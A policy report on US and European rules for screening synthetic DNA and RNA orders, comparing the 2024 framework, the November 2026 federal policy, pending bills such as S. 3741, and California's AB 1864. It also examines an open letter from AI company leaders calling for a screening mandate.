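# AI developers' positions on mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders

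## What is DNA synthesis screening, and who has to do it now?

In nucleic acid synthesis screening, companies that make DNA and RNA to order check what a customer has asked for, and who the customer is, before they make or ship it. Laboratories routinely place such orders online. A researcher uploads a sequence, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's building blocks (nucleotides), and the company, called a provider, sends back the physical molecule. The material is used in vaccines, drugs and basic research, but the same service could supply someone who wants to make a dangerous virus or toxin. A team built poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, which showed that this concern is realistic.

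No general United States law requires DNA providers to screen orders. Many do so anyway, and federal guidance on how to screen has existed since 2010. A White House policy of November 2026 will require scientists who receive federal life-science funding to buy only from providers that screen. Other buyers may still use providers that don't.

### What happens to an order

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs a synthesis company, describes how screening works. Software first compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a sequence of concern, meaning DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the order leaves the normal queue and someone investigates it.

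Rules differ on what counts as a match. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 federal framework uses a "best match" test. Software checks each 200-nucleotide window of an order and finds the closest known sequence to that stretch or to the protein it would code for. If the closest sequence belongs to an agent on the federal list of regulated pathogens and toxins, or on the export control list for foreign orders, the stretch is a sequence of concern, unless an identical sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism. Without this exception, screening would delay orders for many harmless genes, because related organisms share much of their DNA.

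Providers check the customer as well as the sequence. For an ordinary order, they confirm the buyer's identity. For a flagged order, they look at the person, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the material. Under federal guidance, which the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) summarises in *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, providers and resellers should verify every recipient of a sequence of concern, not only the buyer, and all parties should keep records of each transfer. Investigators can use these records to trace material back to a buyer, and auditors can use them to see whether the provider did the checks.

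The sources seem to disagree about how much screening costs. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, points to low-cost tools, including three free ones. Gammack calls screening operationally costly. Both can be right, because free software does the comparison, but the provider still has to review flagged orders and loses revenue when it turns a customer away. A competitor that skips the checks avoids these costs and may win the order.

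### Why AI developers point to DNA orders

People who work on biosecurity describe synthetic DNA as a material chokepoint, meaning a physical input that a weapon maker must obtain and that a few suppliers control. DNA has to come from a supplier or a machine, so it is easier to control than information, which anyone can copy and nobody can recall. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes the companies that make DNA from a customer's text file as the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists.

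Screening by DNA providers appeals to the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models because it works whichever model a customer consulted, and even if the customer consulted none. A developer can train its own model to refuse dangerous biological requests, but the person refused may try a competitor's model or one whose weights anybody can download. In an open letter in June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked for legislation, as the letter's co-organiser records in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

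Screening is not a complete defence. Gammack expects AI-assisted design to make current screening software less reliable. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who write for a foundation that funds screening work, acknowledge that they may one day have to give screening lower priority.

### From voluntary checks to a funding condition

Private groups acted on screening before the US government did. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe the American system as a series of reactive steps, with software for voluntary screening appearing in the mid-2000s. In 2006, journalists at the *Guardian* bought a piece of smallpox DNA by mail order. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), suggests that the controversy may have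 helped push governments and companies to act, and a federal advisory board recommended screening infrastructure the next year.

In 2009 leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members commit to a common protocol for checking sequences and customers, keeping records, and flagging doubtful orders to the authorities, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. In 2017 the consortium estimated that its members accounted for 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* infers from this that a fifth of production goes unscreened. That does not follow, because a company can screen without joining, and the estimate is also nine years old. It does show that a voluntary consortium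 can cover most of a market without binding the companies outside it.

The government began with advice from its health department, HHS. *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (HHS, 2010) recommended baseline standards to help providers fill orders without breaking existing federal rules on certain dangerous agents and their export, but it did not require providers to screen. HHS (2023) later extended the guidance to synthetic nucleic acids generally and to makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that produce DNA or RNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

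AI policy gave screening its first real leverage. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 (Executive Order 14110) instructed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework. OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024, presenting it as a way to manage AI's risks while keeping its benefits for biology. Agencies that fund life-science research were to make their grantees buy only from providers that followed the framework. Providers showed that they followed it by posting a public statement, one of the duties that Rutgers University in New Jersey listed for its researchers. The first duties took effect on 26 April 2025.

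President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, but the framework stayed in effect. On 5 May, nine days after the screening requirement began, he signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, which told agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* interprets the order as accelerating screening policy, because it called for enforcement mechanisms. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recommended that the new rule cover whole institutions. It also asked Congress to put the requirement into law, since a later administration could otherwise reverse it and weaken providers' incentive to invest in screening.

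The White House repeated the commitment in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan's biosecurity section recommended that all institutions with federal research funding use providers that screen sequences and verify customers, and that this be enforced rather than left to voluntary attestation. It also proposed a mechanism for providers to share data on potentially malicious customers. Before writing the plan, OSTP held a public consultation from February to 15 March 2025, which drew more than 10,000 comments, including replies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The request was open-ended, so any developer that raised DNA synthesis did so unprompted. Because the companies were also answering the same question in the same few weeks, their replies are unusually good evidence of their priorities.

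The 90 days passed without a replacement. A stricter stage of the 2024 framework was still scheduled for 13 October 2026, and eleven days before that date Ram complained that the guidance needed to apply it had not come out.

### The November 2026 policy

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, explains the policy's main terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesizers, from certified "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must verify their customers and run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener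 (the software or service that checks sequences) that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.

The table compares these terms with the 2024 framework, on the accounts that Rutgers and NTI give.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length to screen | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Proof that screening works | The provider's own public statement | NIST verifies screeners and tests both screeners and suppliers |
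| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Suspicious orders | Providers report them | Providers report unresolved concerns; screeners report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized |

Outside verification of screening is a larger change than the 50-nucleotide threshold, which has attracted attention but was already scheduled under the old framework. Until now, providers declared their own compliance. NIST will now write the standards, maintain the official list of sequences of concern, and test whether screeners and suppliers detect the sequences they should. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to a *Science* report quoted in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

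Benchtop machines need their own rules because laboratories can use them to make DNA without ordering it from a provider. The policy requires the machine to obtain authorization for each job, but allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The requirement applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for machines already in laboratories but does not require it, a limitation that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raises in the same article.

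The policy penalizes the buyer. It ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A grantee that breaks the rule can lose its funding at once and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to police purchasing centrally. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects a lot of extra work for university biosafety officers.

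The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and applies in full from October 2027. No federal rule compels a provider to screen orders now, and none will in 2027 either. A provider will have to screen if it wants customers with federal grants, but it can ignore the policy if it sells only to private laboratories, companies or individuals.

It is uncertain whether the funding rule will also spread screening to the private market. Esvelt hopes that providers will extend the checks to all their customers, and a company that has already paid for a verified screener has some reason to. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that conditions on access to the American market could similarly spread screening abroad through commercial incentives. Such incentives could plausibly work on firms with a mixed clientele, but not on the firms that matter most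 here, which have no federally funded customers to lose. The policy's text includes the hope that implementation "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI finds no mechanism for achieving this. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and California's AB 1864 instead place duties on providers.

Supporters of screening still want a statute for two further reasons. A future president can rewrite an executive policy, as the fate of the 2024 framework suggests. NIST's duties are also "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the money is assured, though the agency has to do most of its work in under a year.

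### Five kinds of evidence of support

A screening law would bind companies that sell DNA. AI developers that don't sell DNA would have no obligations under it, so they can praise the idea and give up almost nothing. It is harder to establish what developers have done to bring such a law about. The public record offers five kinds of evidence, which differ considerably in how much they commit a company.

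The weakest form of support is a general statement that screening is valuable or belongs among sensible safeguards. A company can say this and still be content with voluntary guidance. A call for a mandate is more definite because it asks for a legal duty on all providers, including those that would rather not screen. Who makes the call also matters. A chief executive's signature on an open letter shows what that person was willing to endorse and carries weight inside the company, but it is not a corporate position or an instruction to the company's lobbyists.

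An endorsement is a company's public statement that it supports a named bill. By endorsing a bill, the company accepts a particular text, including the regulator, exemptions and penalties, and legislators can hold the company to that position when the bill comes up for a vote. Gammack comes close to an endorsement on behalf of a synthesis company when he writes that the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, would move the country in the right direction.

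Organisations that lobby in Washington file a quarterly report, on a form called the LD-2, listing the issues and bills their lobbyists worked on. The form gives one dollar total for the quarter, with no breakdown by bill, and filers don't have to disclose whether they were for or against a bill. A report that names a screening bill is therefore good evidence that a company lobbied on it, but is evidence of support only when the company has also taken a public position.

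Funding is the most demanding test of a developer's support for screening. A developer can spend its own money on screening tools or on the groups that build them. It can also press Congress to spend public money, and the wording of that request matters because an authorization only permits Congress to spend a sum, and an appropriation is needed to provide it. NIST could receive a long list of duties and an authorization to pay for them, and still have no money to test screeners.

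## What would the proposed laws require?

Since July 2023, members of Congress have introduced five main bills on DNA synthesis screening. Three would create a mandate, and the other two would give providers better guidance or technical standards without requiring them to follow either. None has become law, but California's governor signed a state mandate on 30 September 2026.

A mandate would cover buyers that the November 2026 federal policy leaves out. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. An AI developer that supports "screening legislation" may want a law that covers this research, or only better standards for companies that already screen.

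The table compares the terms of four federal bills and the California law. It leaves out the newest federal bill, H.R. 10197, because neither NTI nor the bill tracker behind Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) describes the bill's terms.

| | Securing Gene Synthesis Act (S. 2400) | Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act (S. 2356) | Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029) | Cotton-Klobuchar bill (S. 3741) | California AB 1864 |
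|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Mandate | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standards | Mandate | State mandate |
| Who is covered | Providers, distributors and equipment makers | Nobody is bound; the guidance addresses providers and equipment makers | Nobody is bound | Companies that make and sell DNA or RNA to US customers; sellers of synthesis equipment | Providers and benchtop makers that produce in California or sell there |
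| What they must check | Orders, for possible misuse | Orders and customers (recommended) | Nothing | Orders and customers | Orders and customers, as the 2024 federal framework describes |
| Who writes the rules | HHS | HHS | NIST develops standards | Commerce Department, with NIST | The state adopted the 2024 federal framework |
| Test of compliance | HHS verifies companies | None | None; NIST studies test methods | Audits and adversarial tests at random intervals | The company's own public statement |
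| Penalty | Loss of federal research funding | None | None | Up to $500,000 for a person, $750,000 for a company | Up to $5,000 a day |
| Benchtop machines | Makers must use screening protocols | Built-in safeguards (recommended) | Not mentioned | Sellers must screen and verify customers; Commerce settles the details | Makers must follow the framework |
| Status | Lapsed in January 2025 | Lapsed in January 2025 | Passed the House on 20 July 2026; sent to Senate committee | In Senate committee | Signed on 30 September 2026 |

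### The bills of 2023

The earliest proposed mandate was the *Securing Gene Synthesis Act*, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2023, with a companion House bill from Representative Anna Eshoo. The Senate bill would require the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write a regulation making gene synthesis providers and makers of synthesis equipment use screening protocols that detect misuse. HHS would verify that each company complied and could charge fees to pay for enforcement. Federal agencies and anyone receiving federal funds could buy only from companies that HHS had verified.

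The bill left much of the regulation's content to HHS. It required the department to choose protocols whose benefits exceeded their costs, and allowed it to exempt classes of companies after a similar comparison. The bill defined the shortest sequence that providers must screen as the minimum length at which screening gives enough information for an unambiguous answer about misuse, but it didn't set a number. It also contained nothing about checking customers, so HHS would have had to decide whether its regulation covered that.

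The bill's penalty was weak because it consisted of revoking or withholding federal research funding, which would worry a university but not a provider without federal grants. The penalty clause also refers to the paragraph about fees, probably by mistake, instead of the paragraphs about screening or purchasing. Since the bill would have amended an existing law on dangerous pathogens and toxins, that law's penalties might also have applied.

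Senators John Hickenlooper and Ted Budd had introduced a milder bill the day before. Their *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (2023, Bill Sponsor site) would have given HHS a year to update its voluntary guidance. The guidance would cover sequence and customer checks, screening software, safeguards inside synthesis machines, and records in formats that computers can read and exchange. HHS would also keep a list of sequences of concern, take public suggestions for it, survey the market and help companies that asked. The bill created no penalties. HHS revised its guidance on its own in 2023, which removed much of the need for the bill.

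Both bills went to the Senate's health committee. For Markey's, Congress Docket's *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023) records no action after that referral.

### The standards bill that passed the House

Representatives Andrea Salinas and Richard McCormick introduced the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* in April 2025. The version prepared for the House floor (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) directs NIST to do research that would make screening more reliable. NIST would test how accurate screening is, develop ways to secure databases of sequences of concern, and work out how providers can demonstrate that their systems work as intended. A consortium of companies, universities, non-profits and customers would agree on best practices, and NIST would report to Congress within 18 months of the consortium's first meeting.

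The House passed the bill on 20 July 2026 under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. The *Congressional Record* on the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) shows no roll call, so there is no list of who voted for it. The only speakers were Salinas and Brian Babin, the chairman of the House science committee, and both supported the bill. Babin told members that it "does not create a new regulatory regime".

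The Senate received the bill the next day and sent it to its commerce committee, according to BillTrack50. The bill was still there at the start of September, according to Modern Action, a site that helps people contact their representatives about bills.

H.R. 3029 would put NIST's research and the consortium into law, although the November 2026 policy already gives NIST much of the same work. The bill would make a screening mandate easier to enforce but would not impose one, so support for the bill is not support for a mandate. Hopkins warns that without validated ways to measure whether screening tools work, a legal duty to screen could become a compliance exercise with little security value.

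### The two federal mandates now pending

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. Hopkins describes it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening by the private sector. The bill would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules, then require it to review them at least every two years.

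The bill covers companies that make and sell synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and companies that sell synthesis machines there. Foreign providers would have to screen orders from American customers, but American providers would not have to screen their exports. The definition expressly includes resellers of machines but seems to exclude firms that only resell DNA, since a provider must both make and sell the material. NTI wants the final law to cover all resellers and foreign customers too.

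Commerce would draw up the list of sequences of concern after consulting other agencies, companies and scientists. Providers would have to screen orders for every sequence on the list, verify each customer's identity, and verify that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy. The public could propose additions to the list, and Commerce could use a fast procedure to add a sequence provisionally when a new danger appeared.

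The bill also addresses split orders, in which a buyer orders a pathogen's genome in pieces from several providers so that none sees enough of it to become suspicious. According to ARI (2026), the bill's shared detection system is meant to uncover this disguise. Providers would need to be able to submit information about potentially dangerous orders to a central mechanism, run by Commerce or an independent organisation, which would look for matching pieces while protecting customers' privacy. The mechanism would only receive information about orders for potential sequences of concern, so a piece that looked harmless to every provider might never be reported.

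Auditors would check whether companies had properly screened orders and customers, and testers would try to get dangerous orders past them at random intervals. A company that failed would lose its certification if it didn't fix the problem within a grace period. The attorney general could sue a company that broke the rules or deceived the government, and a court could order it to stop and award damages of up to $750,000, or $500,000 against an individual. The bill does not specify whether each improper sale would count separately. Separate counts could expose a careless provider to very large damages, while a big company might treat a single $750,000 award as an acceptable cost.

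In some respects S. 3741 is less specific than the November 2026 policy. Unlike the policy, it sets no minimum sequence length and doesn't require recordkeeping. It makes sellers of benchtop machines responsible for screening but doesn't specify whether a machine must refuse an unauthorized job. Commerce could add all of this in its rules. In their June 2026 letter, AI company leaders asked for recordkeeping as well as screening, so the bill as written would meet only part of their request.

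The new rules would replace earlier voluntary federal guidance. The November policy is a condition of funding, so the bill would probably leave it in place, and providers with federally funded customers might have to comply with both. S. 3741 would also bar recipients of federal money from buying from providers that break the rules.

The bill calls screening a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader biosecurity strategy. Other sections would have OSTP review which agencies are responsible for biosecurity and NIST set up a "sandbox", a controlled setting in which outside experts could test new safeguards and ways of governing biotechnology.

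H.R. 10197, a House bill on the same subject, followed on 31 August 2026. According to its official title, it would improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, where Policy Soup lists no activity on it. S. 3741 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Neither bill appears to have had a committee vote.

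On 12 November NTI urged the sponsors and committee leaders to combine the two bills. It wants the combined law to keep the timetable in S. 3741 and to authorize NIST to test screeners, including on AI-designed sequences.

### California's law

California's AB 1864, by Assembly member Marc Berman, forbids synthetic DNA providers and makers of benchtop DNA synthesis machines to produce in the state, or sell to customers there, unless they follow the federal Office of Science and Technology Policy's 2024 framework and publicly state that they do. The framework was written as a condition of federal funding, so much of it is worded as what companies "should" do. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), makes every "should" a requirement but leaves steps that are only "encouraged" in the framework voluntary.

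The Assembly approved the final text by 77 votes to none on 20 August. California laws signed in the autumn usually take effect on 1 January, so the first duties should apply from the start of 2027. The framework's stricter second stage, with its 50-nucleotide threshold, applies from 13 October 2027, a year later than the original federal date. According to *A risk-based framework*, that stage also extends screening to sequences known to cause harm even if they don't come from a regulated pathogen or toxin, and requires a way to detect short pieces that a buyer could assemble into a dangerous sequence.

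The legislature tied the law to the September 2024 version of the framework, and federal revisions have no effect unless the legislature amends the statute. Five weeks after the governor signed the law, the White House replaced that framework with the November policy, so California will enforce a standard the federal government has abandoned. For most of 2027, the mismatch may make little practical difference to a provider that also serves federal grantees, because it will be preparing for the stricter federal tests. A provider with only private customers in California will have to meet only the older standard.

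The law's main weakness is verification. A company declares its own compliance, and the statute provides for no audits or test orders. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $5,000 per day of violation, which would reach the $750,000 in the Cotton-Klobuchar bill after 150 days. But the attorney general first has to discover that a company's public statement is false.

### What happens when this Congress ends

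The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law or gone to the president by then lapses. H.R. 3029, which the House has passed, would have to start again in committee under a new number. S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 would also lapse, although members could reintroduce the same text.

AGORA's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the 2024 version of the standards bill as defunct. Salinas and McCormick reintroduced the bill as H.R. 3029 in April 2025, and the House passed it 15 months later.

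H.R. 3029 could still become law if the Senate passes the same text before January. The two mandates are much further from passage, and NTI is already aiming for enactment early in the next Congress. A developer that endorsed S. 3741 in 2026 will have to decide whether to support its successor, which may have different terms. California's law doesn't depend on whether these federal bills pass.

### Objections to a mandate

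One long-standing objection is that nobody can define precisely what providers should look for. In 2006 the federal advisory board on biosecurity reported that scientists disagreed about how to identify sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and how to screen for them. The board expected this disagreement to make it hard to write a suitable regulatory framework, as Epstein and colleagues recount.

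In 2004, Congress made it a crime to synthesize smallpox virus without authorization, and defined the virus to include derivatives that share more than 85% of its genetic sequence. The definition arguably covered vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine. DNA companies feared that filling an order could implicate them in a crime punishable by at least 25 years in prison.

Officials who took up screening in 2007 preferred voluntary guidance, partly because they could update it more easily than a law. The advisory board had instead recommended mandatory common standards for screening, despite the scientific disagreement, though it also wanted Congress to repeal the smallpox provision.

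S. 3741 avoids the mistake of 2004 by leaving the definition out of the statute. Commerce would maintain the list and could change it without a new act of Congress. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out that companies compile their lists independently, so a customer could try several companies until one failed to flag the sequence. The difficulty of definition justifies keeping the list flexible, but not leaving each company to write its own.

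Hopkins warns that AI-assisted design may quickly make list-based rules obsolete. S. 3741 would require providers to screen for listed sequences. It would also direct NIST to research models that predict what a sequence does. Such models might catch a dangerous design that resembles nothing on the list, but they would have to work reliably before providers could depend on them. California is more exposed to this problem because its legislature has to act before the state can adopt a newer framework.

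A second objection is that much of the new cost would fall on small companies. Hopkins reports that by 2024 major providers commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. Epstein and colleagues report that companies already found expert review of flagged orders costly in the late 2000s, when falling DNA prices left little margin to pay for it.

The Cotton-Klobuchar bill includes measures to limit the burden of screening. Providers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and Commerce would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. A provider could also ask the government for help with an ambiguous result. Hopkins recommends expanding the market for outside screening services, so that small providers could buy screening instead of building their own systems. A mandate would also stop competitors from undercutting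 a careful company by skipping the checks.

None of these measures removes the cost, and the maximum fine is the same for a start-up as for a market leader. But exempting small providers would defeat the purpose of the rules, because a buyer with bad intentions could order from one of them. Cheap screening services and government help are better than an exemption, provided they are available when the rules take effect.

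The third objection is that large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. Hopkins calls this a risk of regulatory capture, because big firms can absorb compliance costs more easily, so regulation may protect them from new competitors. Large firms might also push for weaker checks. In 2009, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then two of the largest DNA manufacturers, proposed replacing expert review with an automated comparison against a preselected list, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. According to Epstein and colleagues, the proposal's supporters withdrew it within months, after critics said it was less effective than what many firms already did.

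Public standards would give large firms less room to do this. Hopkins argues that clear, public NIST standards and competition among screening services would lower the barriers for small providers. S. 3741 also requires Commerce to accept public suggestions for the list. These protections are weaker where the rules concern cost, such as how much human review a flagged order needs, because companies will know far more about their own operations than officials do. Large providers may support a mandate because they are concerned about security, because they want rivals to bear the costs they already pay, or both. Most AI developers don't sell DNA, so they don't have the second motive.

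### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union may adopt a mandate before the United States does. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would require screening by all businesses that make or sell synthetic nucleic acids in the EU. Member states would audit providers according to risk and could impose penalties of up to 5% of annual global revenue. For any company with revenue above $15 million, that maximum exceeds the $750,000 in the Cotton-Klobuchar bill. Hopkins expects the act to be adopted in 2027. The United Kingdom's October 2024 guidance covers both sequence and customer checks, but it is voluntary and has no equivalent of the American funding condition. Such gaps matter because DNA is sold internationally. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more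 than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. An American mandate would cover foreign companies' sales to American customers, who make roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases by Hopkins's estimate, but not their sales elsewhere.

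## What did the AI company leaders ask for in June 2026?

On 3 June 2026, senior figures from five AI developers joined scientists, DNA companies and former security officials in an open letter asking American legislators to make screening mandatory. By then the Cotton-Klobuchar bill had spent four months in a Senate committee. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress (IFP) and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organised the letter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, describes IFP as nonpartisan and FAI as conservative-leaning.

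Accounts of the letter carry different dates. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) puts the letter's release late on 3 June. FAI posted the text on 4 June, and several news reports followed on 5 June.

### What the signatories asked for

The leaders' central request was a legal duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and for "the equipment needed to make them", according to the text that FAI published. The wording on equipment is ambiguous. It could mean that manufacturers check who is buying a benchtop synthesizer, but a later sentence describes manufacturers checking "synthesis requests" for sequences of concern, which suggests a check on every job a laboratory runs on the machine. That is much more demanding, because the manufacturer has to build screening into the machine or connect it to an outside service. The November 2026 policy requires this of new machines, while S. 3741 leaves the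 question open.

Providers would also have to verify that a customer is legitimate before shipping an order. The signatories call screening one of the least disruptive biosecurity measures available, and whether that is true depends largely on these checks. The Institute for Progress, the co-organiser, argues in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (4 June 2026) that comparing sequences is already cheap and that the main expense is reviewing a buyer's publications, employer and sanctions status. The guide cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of this review from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer with no loss of accuracy. If small providers can achieve similar savings, the signatories' claim is reasonable for ordinary orders, though difficult cases will still need an expert.

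Third, the signatories ask that providers keep records of orders and sequences, so that investigators can trace a dangerous product to its source even if it passed the initial screening. Records would be especially useful against split orders, because screening under S. 3741 might miss pieces that look harmless on their own, but complete records would let investigators reconstruct the whole order afterwards. The signatories don't specify how long providers should keep the records.

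The signatories add that knowing an order is traceable deters misuse. They offer no evidence, but the Institute for Progress compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars were protected. The comparison is limited because someone planning a mass killing may accept being caught afterwards, whereas a car thief wants to stay free and steal again.

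The signatories asked Congress to act "this session", which had at most seven months left. They also applauded "the legislative efforts currently underway" without identifying them. Of the two federal screening bills then pending, only S. 3741 would create a mandate.

The signatories made a weaker request of the states, saying they "should also consider" requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines, so that the country gets a consistent standard instead of conflicting laws. California did almost exactly this, but within weeks its law no longer matched federal policy, the kind of inconsistency the signatories wanted to avoid. Gammack, who signed the letter as head of the synthesis company Ansa Biotechnologies, later credited California for acting but argued for a single federal standard because differing state rules would be easy to evade.

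### What the letter leaves out

The letter names no bill, regulator, minimum sequence length or penalty, and it doesn't mention audits or test orders. A legislator could satisfy its wording with self-declared compliance, as in California, or with the outside checks in S. 3741, but the two would offer very different protection. Gammack went further in his later article, arguing that a rule without audits or consequences is really a voluntary guideline.

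The signatories also don't ask for public money, although somebody would have to pay officials to write rules, test screening software and investigate violations. They propose no duties for AI developers, so critics could accuse the companies of wanting to shift regulation onto another industry. The November policy similarly places responsibility on suppliers and their customers and not necessarily on developers of AI models, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out.

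The request also covers only the United States, but DNA can be ordered and shipped worldwide, according to Euronews' *Tech giants warn AI safety gaps could hand bioweapons to bad actors* (2026). The Institute for Progress counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, 25% of them American, 33% Chinese and 11% in the European Union. The signatories don't mention foreign companies' sales to American customers, which S. 3741 would cover.

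### Why voluntary screening might not be enough

The letter's signatories praise the largest providers for screening voluntarily, then call for a mandate without explaining why voluntary screening falls short. The Institute for Progress explains why in its guide. Providers see little risk because there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, and they bear the cost of screening that mainly benefits the public. The guide also reports that the institute's staff had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome shipped to a shared office with no questions asked.

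The institute worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model how much protection different levels of screening would provide. The model follows an attacker who may be deterred from ordering, recognise a provider that doesn't screen, get caught, or try again after failing. Raising the share of providers that screen from 10% to 20% makes little difference, because the attacker can easily find another supplier. The benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%, and the institute wants more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030. That target is a share of companies, while the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's 80% estimate from 2017 was a share of production capacity, so the estimate doesn't show that the target is close. Small companies that don't screen still matter, because an attacker could place a small order with one of them.

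The result depends on attackers not knowing which providers screen. The institute therefore warns against publishing lists of companies that do, because attackers could use them to find the ones that don't. This is a problem for the November policy, because grantees need to know which suppliers are certified. A mandate on every provider avoids much of this problem, so the model supports the letter's request better than it supports a funding condition. However, the model was built by an organisation that campaigns for mandates, and its percentages are rough guides.

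### The claims about AI

The letter's claims about AI are more cautious than much of the coverage suggested. The signatories write that AI systems outperform PhD virologists on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures, even in the virologists' own specialities. This claim is about answering questions, and someone who gets good answers may still fail to carry out the procedure.

They consider the trend hard to dispute but describe the evidence about what it means for present-day threats as "genuinely mixed". They warn of a "real possibility" that lack of knowledge will become much less of a barrier to obtaining biological weapons in the future. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* presented this possibility as a finding, reporting that the executives had cited evidence that AI is already eroding those barriers.

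The letter also doesn't cover AI tools that design new DNA sequences. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has warned that current screening might not detect such sequences, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Institute for Progress considers this problem real but less urgent, because as long as many providers don't screen, an attacker can buy from one of them without using AI to disguise the order.

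The signatories said that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", because scientists and governments recognised the biosecurity case decades ago. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore sign the same text, so a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory believes about AI risk.

### Who signed from the AI companies

Eleven signatories work for AI developers or for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

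| Organisation | Signatory | Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Chief executive and co-founder |
| OpenAI | Jason Kwon | Chief strategy officer |
| OpenAI | Boaz Barak | Member of technical staff; professor at Harvard |
| OpenAI Foundation | Wojciech Zaremba | Head of AI resilience; co-founder of OpenAI |
| OpenAI Foundation | Jacob Trefethen | Head of life sciences and curing diseases |
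| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder |
| Google | Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind |
| Google | Pushmeet Kohli | Chief scientist, Google Cloud; vice president, Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive, Microsoft AI |
| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer |
| Meta | Alexandr Wang | Chief AI officer |

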